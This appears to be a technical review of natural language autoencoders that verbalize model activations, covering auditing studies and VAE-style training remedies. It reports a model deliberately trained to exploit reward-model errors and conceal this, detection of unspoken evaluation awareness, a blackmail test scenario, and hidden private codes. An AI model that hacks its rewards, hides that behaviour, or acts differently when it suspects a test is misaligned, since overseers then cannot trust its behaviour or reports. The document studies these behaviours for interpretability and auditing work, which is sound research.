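Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on an investigation with a known answer. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit errors in its reward model, the network that scores answers during training. The researchers first trained it on made-up documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 such errors, for example a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and hide this.

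An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the root cause. The agent succeeded only if its report established that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited reward-model errors. The researchers varied the agent's tools, which could include the NLA, a search of the training data and a sparse autoencoder (which breaks an activation into a large set of learned features). The NLA and the sparse autoencoder were both trained on general text that did not include the Oxford documents.

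Agents with the NLA could find the root cause without access to the model's training data. Dubach, in a blog post about the method, reports a success rate of 12 to 15 percent, four to five times that of the baselines. The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data. It didn't help those that could search only the pretraining documents, because they quickly found the Oxford study by searching for "reward model". It also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents discovered. The sparse autoencoder revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not what connected them.

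The result shows that NLAs can help with an audit, but it is weaker evidence about where the claims came from. The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had also learned about the Oxford study and could have recalled it from its own weights, as Li and colleagues' verbalizers did with the fantasy facts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves describe NLA training as bringing out the model's hidden knowledge.

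NLAs for a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, which suggests that the activation mattered. If the NLAs for both layers started from the same misaligned model, recall alone would not explain the difference. Earlier work had also found features for reward-model bias near the middle of the network but not at later layers. Giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would test this more directly. If the verbalizer still named the Oxford study, it would be making the claim regardless of what the activation contained.

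In another case, training data confirmed what the explanations suggested. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned that language well before the model switched to it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

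### Does the model think it is being tested?

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so auditors want to know when it suspects a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations at 50 random tokens of each Opus 4.6 response and flagged the response if any explanation referred to an evaluation. Nobody can observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so they made three changes that should affect that belief and checked whether the flags changed too.

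Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* first compares tests with real use. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of responses were flagged, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, compared with less than 1 percent in real conversations on claude.ai. Second, adding a vector for evaluation awareness to the model's activations raised the rate on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Third, rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise.

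The second change gives the best evidence that the explanations are not just habit, because the researchers altered the activations and the explanations changed in the expected direction. The percentages mean little, since checking more tokens would produce more flags. The method can also miss obvious cases. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the model openly mentioned being tested more often than the NLA flagged it, probably because few of the 50 tokens came from the part of the response where the model mentioned it.

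Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken awareness of evaluation. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but not that it must be a belief about being tested. A state that represents artificial prompts or a benchmark's format would respond to all three changes the same way.

The NLA flagged two of the 50 real coding sessions in one comparison group, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The explanations may have correctly reported the topic, but that doesn't mean the model thought it was being tested. Testing the NLA on real requests that look like benchmark questions, and on tests that look like ordinary requests, would help separate the two interpretations. If the flags followed the prompt's appearance in both cases, they would be poor evidence of whether the model believed it was being tested.

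## Which remedies work when the code is text

The remedies for collapse in VAEs are meant to put more information into the code or make the decoder use it. A working natural language autoencoder (NLA) largely does both already, since its reconstructor receives only the text, and the text can identify one activation among a thousand. However, many details in the text are false, and some words may carry a meaning that only the reconstructor has learned. A remedy is therefore worth using on an NLA only if it makes the explanations more accurate or easier to understand, and some of the VAE remedies would probably do the opposite.

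### Annealing the penalty

KL annealing delays the penalty on information until a VAE's decoder has learned what the codes mean. It has a direct counterpart only where the penalty is on information. The penalty in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* is of this kind because its reference model never sees the activation. The usual NLA penalty instead measures how far the verbalizer has moved from its warm-started version. Giving that penalty a low weight early in training would loosen the pull towards ordinary English rather than protect information. It would do so while the two models are settling on what words mean, when a private code could most easily start.

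This is an inference, and it matters little if the penalty is as weak as the earlier estimate suggests.

Under a true rate penalty, annealing has the same limit as in a VAE. In the earlier example, the detailed text stopped being worthwhile at weights above 0.0033, so a schedule that ends at 0.004 should end with a text that gives only the topic, however slowly the weight rises. At a lower final weight, annealing could keep a run from getting stuck with an empty text, but the warm start already guards against that.

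Neither Chalnev nor Bazzani and Mossing compared weight schedules. A decisive experiment would train NLAs with each kind of reference model under constant, rising and falling weights. It would then measure how accurate the verbalizer's claims are, and how well a reconstructor that never trained with the verbalizer can use its texts. If the argument above is right, a rising weight should do the most harm when the reference is the warm-started verbalizer.

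### Pretraining

Pretraining the encoder gave text VAEs informative codes at the start of training, but the codes stayed informative only when pretraining was combined with annealing or free bits. The warm start likewise gives an NLA informative codes to begin with. It is the only VAE remedy that NLAs clearly need, since some runs without it drifted into garbled text.

The warm start also has lasting effects on what the verbalizer writes. Claude wrote its descriptions as short paragraphs with bold topic headings, and the Claude NLAs kept that format throughout reinforcement learning. The false-description experiment showed that some errors last too. Training quickly removed the Carthage sentence, which never varied, but it seems much worse at correcting false claims that vary with the activation.

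Teams have used quite different material for this stage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ask Claude to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text, with a prompt they say "deliberately leads the witness". They accept that this introduces unknown biases, and try to limit them by using mostly ordinary text instead of chats. Chalnev used about 50,000 examples, some of which asked the verbalizer to predict the tokens around an activation. The trained verbalizer's texts are mostly guesses about the surrounding context, and Chalnev suspects that training reinforces whichever habit the verbalizer starts with.

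Good descriptions are not enough, since the share of plausible claims fell during reinforcement learning even with Claude's usual descriptions. A useful trial would train one NLA on those descriptions and a second on a version from which a checker had removed every claim the source text does not support. If the second NLA were still more accurate after 1,000 or more updates, cleaning the descriptions would be an easy way to improve accuracy. If the difference disappeared, it would be better to change the reward.

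### Free bits and the length limit

Free bits let a VAE's code carry a set amount of information, called the floor, without a penalty. NLA explanations mostly do not lack information, so a floor would fix little. It could even do harm if applied to the usual penalty on moving away from the warm-started verbalizer. A floor of 14 nats would let the verbalizer move that far without a penalty, which is enough for the 20 hidden two-way choices in the earlier example.

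With Chalnev's penalty, a floor would work much as it does in a VAE. In the earlier example, the detailed text had a KL term of 70 nats, so at a weight of 0.01 it lost to the text that gave only the topic. A floor of 70 nats would make the penalty equal for both, so the detailed text would win at any weight. Lowering the weight would also work and is simpler. Both conclusions are inferences from the objective. A trial would be worth running only if someone first found an NLA whose text was losing information under a rate penalty.

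NLAs do have a hard limit on information, but it only sets a maximum. Chalnev allows 128 tokens per text, Bazzani and Mossing allow 150, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues allow just under 500. In principle this maximum is very high, since 150 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry about 1,700 nats. Ordinary English uses only a fraction of that, so in practice each phrase in the text leaves less room for others.

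The limit on explanation length is a weak safeguard against copying. Bazzani and Mossing's contexts have at most 300 tokens, so an explanation could repeat half of the longest ones. Copying only the last few words of a text could be enough, since they account for much of the activation.

A tighter token limit might remove false details that contribute little, or it might remove true ones first. Training otherwise identical NLAs with limits of 50, 150 and 500 tokens would show which happens. The comparison should measure both the number and the share of supported claims in each explanation, because a very short text can be accurate by stating almost nothing.

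### Weaker and unrelated reconstructors

Word dropout and short windows hide earlier tokens from a VAE's decoder, but a reconstructor has no earlier tokens to hide. One can still make it smaller, stop it from adapting to the verbalizer, or replace it with one from another source. These changes would serve a different purpose than they do in a VAE. If the reconstructor cannot learn new meanings for words, training would favor a verbalizer that keeps the usual ones.

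Changing the reconstructor's size looks like the least promising remedy. Standard reconstructors already keep only the target model's first layers, and private codes appeared even in Dingeto's very small models. In a separate experiment, statements were no more accurate with a 3-billion-parameter reconstructor than with a 0.5-billion-parameter one.

Freezing the reconstructor after the warm start would stop it from learning a private code. Lek and colleagues used a frozen reconstructor as a check while training their own kind of NLA on Qwen2.5-7B. It scored explanations from update 200 at 0.466 and those from the warm start at 0.332, so at least part of the verbalizer's improvement did not depend on the reconstructor adapting. Over the same period, the reconstructor that kept training improved by 38.8 units on the newer explanations and by only 5.7 on the old ones. That difference could come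 from private conventions or from practice with a new style.

If the reconstructor is frozen during training, its weaknesses stay fixed, and reinforcement learning would probably find odd wordings that exploit them. The reconstructor also couldn't learn to use kinds of true statements that the warm start didn't contain.

An unrelated reconstructor can reveal private conventions because it was not part of the training that formed them. Denamganaï took the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B and exchanged their reconstructors, without retraining either. A vector from Gemma's reconstructor cannot be compared with a Qwen activation, since the two have different lengths and meanings. Denamganaï therefore gave the same reconstructor both the explanation and the candidate accounts of the conversation, and picked the account whose vector was closest to the explanation's. The table shows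 the original reconstructor's gain over the wrong-explanation baseline minus the swapped reconstructor's gain, in percentage points.

| Explanations | Candidate accounts | Advantage of the original reconstructor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Original wording | −0.3 | −7.4 to 6.8 |
| Qwen | True account paraphrased | −5.3 | −18.3 to 8.4 |
| Gemma | Original wording | 12.2 | 4.5 to 19.9 |
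| Gemma | True account paraphrased | −18.0 | −31.9 to −4.8 |

For Qwen, the original reconstructor had no detectable advantage, and it was somewhat worse at the easier task of matching each explanation to its conversation. For Gemma, it did better with the original wording, which suggests some shared conventions, but worse with the paraphrase. Denamganaï has no explanation for that reversal.

The swap is a fairly weak test for private codes. With paraphrased accounts, Qwen's explanations gave neither reconstructor a gain clearly different from zero, so a swap had little performance to remove. Both NLAs also come from the same research team and a similar recipe. If their warm starts taught the same misleading habits, each reconstructor could decode the other's texts and the swap would not reveal the problem.

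Rewording every explanation at random before the reconstructor receives it would be the closest counterpart of word dropout. It would destroy any code hidden in the phrasing, though the released Qwen NLA seems to have little such code. Denamganaï reworded 60 explanations and measured how far each reconstruction turned, as a percentage of the angle between the original reconstruction and the one for a different activation. The median was 2 percent, but 5 percent of the rewordings turned the reconstruction by more than 25 percent, although a judge considered their meaning unchanged. Training on reworded texts might make those cases rarer. It would not remove a code in the content words, such as "paint" in Dingeto's story about Mia, because rewording normally keeps the claim.

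None of these experiments used an unrelated reconstructor during training. A decisive trial would reward the verbalizer for the average score of two reconstructors, its usual partner and one trained only on other models' descriptions. A third reconstructor, not used in training, would test the result. Private codes should lower the second reconstructor's score, so this reward ought to discourage them. It would do less against false details that help any reconstructor. Chalnev instead proposes replacing the reconstructor with a separate generative model of activations, so that guessing the original text would help less. Chalnev had not tried this and was unsure it would work.

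### A stronger reconstructor: Flow-NLA

In September 2026, Lek and colleagues took the opposite approach with Flow-NLA, which gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text. This seems to risk posterior collapse, because the reconstructor could rely on the noisy copy instead of the text.

The aim is to reward information that ordinary reconstruction misses. In the earlier example of four activations pointing up, down, left and right, a text that narrows the choice to left or right doesn't improve the best single guess. But if the reconstructor also receives a noisy activation somewhere between "right" and "up", the text rules out "up", so the estimate moves toward "right" and the error falls. Over all noise levels, the improvement totals about $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, which is the one bit that the text contains.

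Training works as follows:

1. Rescale the activation to a vector $x$ and mix it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, giving $x_t = a_t x + b_t\epsilon$ with $a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$.
2. Give the reconstructor $x_t$, the noise level and the explanation. From its output, compute an estimate $\hat\epsilon$ of the noise.
3. Reward the verbalizer according to the total error across noise levels,

$$R = -\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon\|^2\big]\, d\lambda, \qquad \lambda = \log\frac{a_t^2}{b_t^2}.$$

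The input $x_t$ is nearly clean when $\lambda$ is high, but when $\lambda$ is low, $x_t$ is nearly pure noise, so the text is almost the only useful input.

Lek and colleagues' measurements suggest that the reconstructor nearly ignores the text when there is little noise. At each noise level, they compared the prediction error given the right explanation with the error given a mismatched one, which amounts to a shuffled-code test. On a scale where 0 is clean and 1 is pure noise, the gap was 0.625 at a noise level of 0.95 and only 0.003 at 0.05. An early version of the reward used one random noise level at a time, so it often gave competing explanations almost the same score.

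Adding up the errors across all levels solves this. Lek and colleagues measured where the differences between competing explanations came from in the final reward:

| Range of $\lambda$ | Content of the noisy activation | Share of the variance in reward |
|---|---|---|
| −8 to −4 | Almost all noise | 2.3% |
| −4 to 0 | More noise than signal | 34.9% |
| 0 to 4 | More signal than noise | 60.9% |
| 4 to 8 | Almost all signal | 1.9% |

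The sum works for a reason that connects back to conditional VAEs. At any one noise level, the text can help only with what the noisy activation leaves uncertain. For ideal reconstructors, though, the total benefit across levels equals

$$I(z; x_{\text{cleanest}}) - I(z; x_{\text{noisiest}}),$$

where the two vectors are the noisy activations at the ends of the range. The noisiest one contains almost no information, so the second term is close to zero and the reward covers nearly everything the text conveys about the activation. It follows, although nobody in this work tested it, that a version trained only at low noise would be a good candidate for true posterior collapse. Its text would make hardly any difference to the reward, and even a small rate penalty could empty it.

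The reconstructor's target also moves, because the set of activations that fit a text changes as the verbalizer learns. Lek and colleagues therefore compute rewards with a slowly updated average of the reconstructor's weights, which gives the verbalizer a steadier target. In VAEs, He and colleagues dealt with a similar mismatch by giving the encoder extra updates.

An earlier reward compared the real activation with 16 activations generated from each text. As training went on, the FVE rose from 32 to 50 percent, but the generated activations became too similar to each other outside the 64 main directions of the data, where their variance fell from 96 to 78 percent of the correct value. The FVE did not reflect this because it measures only the average prediction. In the final version, the variance settled at the correct value.

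The results for Flow-NLA are encouraging. The table compares Flow-NLA with ordinary NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained on the same target models. Bad claims are those that the source text contradicts or doesn't support.

| Target model and method | Bad claims | Writing defects per text | Facts about the source | Model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% | 74.9 |
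| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B, ordinary | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% | 82.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% | 84.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, ordinary | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% | 73.6 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% | 69.6 |

The last two columns show how well a judge could answer questions from the explanation alone. The behaviour score, out of 100, measures how well the judge predicted whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Flow-NLA scored only slightly lower on facts about the source, so its texts did not become more accurate simply by leaving everything out. Its behaviour score fell by 2 points for one of the three models and by 4 for another.

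Between 61 and 73 percent of checkable claims were still bad. Flow-NLA mainly prevents the increase that ordinary training causes, keeping the share of bad claims near or below its level after the warm start. Lek and colleagues warn that differences between providers and inference set-ups limit what they can attribute to the objective. Flow-NLA also differs from the standard method in its slowly updated average, so training an ordinary NLA with the same averaging would show how much of the improvement comes from the noisy activations.

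### Extra targets and rewards

The bag-of-words loss added a task to VAE training that could not be done from earlier words and so required the code. An NLA's main task already requires the code, so an extra task can only change which information ends up in the text, and its value depends on choosing the right task.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to get more of the same kind of information into the explanations by training reconstructors to rebuild activations at five layers instead of one. They did this in two different ways and saw no clear benefit. Giving the verbalizer more layers as input was more useful. Its explanations then more often mentioned concepts that the researchers had added at an early layer, and did about as well or better on the other evaluations.

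Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstructor depends on also failed. Dingeto tried this on the released Qwen verbalizer, first by keeping only the best samples and then with reinforcement learning. The training scores rose, but grounded claims did not increase in the independent audit. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed what the score counted.

A reward for accuracy worked better when Bazzani and Mossing used it briefly. They took three NLAs that had finished 500 iterations and trained them for 50 more. Claude Opus 4.8 received the source text, four sampled continuations of it and a group of competing explanations, and gave each explanation a score $s$ from 1 to 9. They added

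$$0.0213 \times \frac{s-5}{4}$$

to the reconstruction reward, phasing it in over the first 25 iterations. The accuracy of claims about the text improved substantially. Vagueness, as Claude rated it, rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer of them mainly by becoming vague. For a text about a Korean language programme, the ordinary NLA invented events at two named American universities. The supervised one described an event involving "Korean language or cultural participation, likely university setting", which was accurate but not very informative. In the later 50-iteration version, the judge was instructed to give almost no credit for vague statements.

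Some vagueness is the right response to uncertainty. Suppose a correct name adds 1 to the score and a wrong one subtracts 1. If a name has a 20 percent chance of being right, stating it loses 0.6 on average, so the verbalizer should leave it out. If the activation never contained the name, the vaguer text is also more faithful to the activation. Vagueness becomes a problem when the text omits details that the activation contains. Testing for this requires facts that a linear probe can recover from the activation, so that one can count how many each version states.

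The reward also favors using the verbalizer's 150 tokens to describe the text, because claims about the model's inner state can't be checked against the source text and so add nothing to the score. This may explain the one clear loss that Bazzani and Mossing found. After the extra training, the NLAs were worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. Those concepts appeared nowhere in the text, so a verbalizer that has learned to stick to the text would tend to omit them. The other evaluations, including the one with secret words, showed no meaningful decline.

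### Stopping early

Early stopping kept the code of an annealed VAE from collapsing. An NLA can also lose useful content during long training, even though its text remains informative.

Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 runs, three for each of four versions of the method, through 500 iterations. Scores on every evaluation rose sharply over the first 100. After that, scores for revealing secret words and added concepts kept rising for most of the training. Scores for hints and for guessing a blogger's age stayed flat, and those for mathematics methods and old books fell, as described earlier.

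They suggest that limited space is part of the reason. As training continues, information that helps more with reconstruction may replace information that helps less, even if an auditor wants what is lost. For example, another quotation from the last line could replace a hint about a book's century.

The Claude NLAs look better in this respect, since their scores on all five of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' evaluations improved during training. However, a language model that could read the full source text would probably do well on all five, so these evaluations provide little evidence about knowledge that is hard to get from the text. Improvement was less consistent in a side experiment, where the researchers trained NLA checkpoints to answer questions about activations. The warm-start checkpoint sometimes beat those trained with reinforcement learning.

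The practical remedy is to save checkpoints and choose between them with a test that resembles the intended use. FVE is a poor guide because it is nearly always highest at the latest checkpoint. The form of the reward can also affect readability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues originally used the logarithm of the reward. In informal tests without the logarithm, training was slower and some scores were slightly lower, but the writing was much better at the same FVE.

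### Training the target model instead

All the remedies so far leave the target model as it is. Dingeto changes the target model so that chosen content is easier to find in its activations. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear classifiers that predict this content from an activation, and trains them together with the model on

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language model}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifiers}}.$$

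A verbalizer can then train on the resulting activations as usual. The classifiers work directly on the activation, so there is no text in between that could hold a private code.

In the small models trained on synthetic stories, new probes recovered all the chosen content, new verbalizers produced correct descriptions of it, and the private codes disappeared. The language-model loss rose by only 0.001 nats.

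Results were more mixed on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. With 64 chosen words, a new probe reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for an unmodified model, and the loss rose by about 0.01 nats. But the verbalizer expressed only part of the information the probe could detect. The words it stated were correct 44 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the unmodified model, and it mentioned 29 percent of the words that were present, compared with 7 percent. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for true words closed the gap between the verbalizer and the probe.

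The first attempt with 512 words failed much as a model does when it reaches a good likelihood without using its code. Each word is rare, so the classifiers reached a low loss by predicting that every word was absent, and new probes could recover nothing. Balancing the loss between present and absent words fixed this, but the language-model loss then rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats.

Dingeto also trained the target model to bring its activations closer to their own reconstructions. This removed content that probes could previously recover, at every strength tested. When the original can change, simplifying it is an easy way to improve the reconstruction. Similarly, a VAE's decoder can close the gap to a lagging encoder by relying less on the code.

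RECAP is most useful as a source of independent checks. A probe ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones with an AUC of 0.965. Dingeto then replaced true words in the explanations with false ones, choosing the changes that hurt the reconstruction score least. Choosing them this way removed about 87 percent of the drop in score that a false word normally causes, yet the probe still detected the false claims with an AUC of 0.952. On the unmodified model, the same kind of probe did no better than chance.

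The method covers only content that someone chose in advance, and it requires training the target model. The effect fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the classifiers stay in place. Content can be easy to recover without affecting what the model does, so a correct explanation of it may reveal little about the model's behaviour.

### The verdicts together

| Remedy for VAEs | Counterpart in an NLA | Evidence | Verdict |
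|---|---|---|---|
| KL annealing | Penalty weight that rises during training | Inference only | Avoid with the usual penalty; rarely needed with a rate penalty |
| Pretraining | Warm start | Several experiments | Necessary, but it passes on errors as well as style |
| Free bits | Part of the penalty removed | Inference only | Little to fix, and could make room for a private code |
| Weaker decoder | Smaller, frozen or unrelated reconstructor | Tests of finished NLAs, but no training with an unrelated reconstructor | Good for auditing; unproven for training |
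| No close counterpart; the decoder becomes stronger | Flow-NLA | Three target models, one research team | The best evidence so far against growing confabulation |
| Auxiliary target | Reward for accurate claims | Three NLAs trained for 50 extra iterations | Useful at the end of training; causes vagueness if used throughout |
| Early stopping | Choosing a checkpoint by task | 12 runs on one target model | Cheap and worth doing |
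| Auxiliary target | Classifiers trained with the target model | Synthetic stories and one small pretrained model | Promising for content chosen in advance |

### An order of steps for training an NLA

1. Try an existing NLA first. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that NLAs for an original model lose little FVE on lightly fine-tuned versions of it. Such a verbalizer also never learned what the fine-tuning taught, so it can't recall that knowledge from its own weights.
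2. If a new NLA is necessary, spend time on the descriptions for the warm start. Check a sample of their claims against the source texts, and remove kinds of claim that are often wrong.
3. Before reinforcement learning, give the reconstructor the explanations of other activations. If the error barely rises, fix the warm start, because the reward will have little to work with.
4. Keep the penalty towards the warm-started verbalizer at a constant weight, without annealing or free bits. Flow-NLA is worth trying at this stage if false details are the main concern and the extra complexity is acceptable.
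5. Save a checkpoint about every 100 iterations. Test each one on a task with known answers that resembles the intended use, and record the share of supported claims separately from the quality of the writing.
6. Choose a checkpoint by those results, then add an accuracy reward for about 50 iterations. Test again afterwards with concepts added to the activations, since this ability may decline.
7. Test the final explanations with a reconstructor that never trained on them, and change individual claims to see which ones matter. If the target model is still in training and certain content has to be checkable, add classifiers for that content and verify the claims with new probes.
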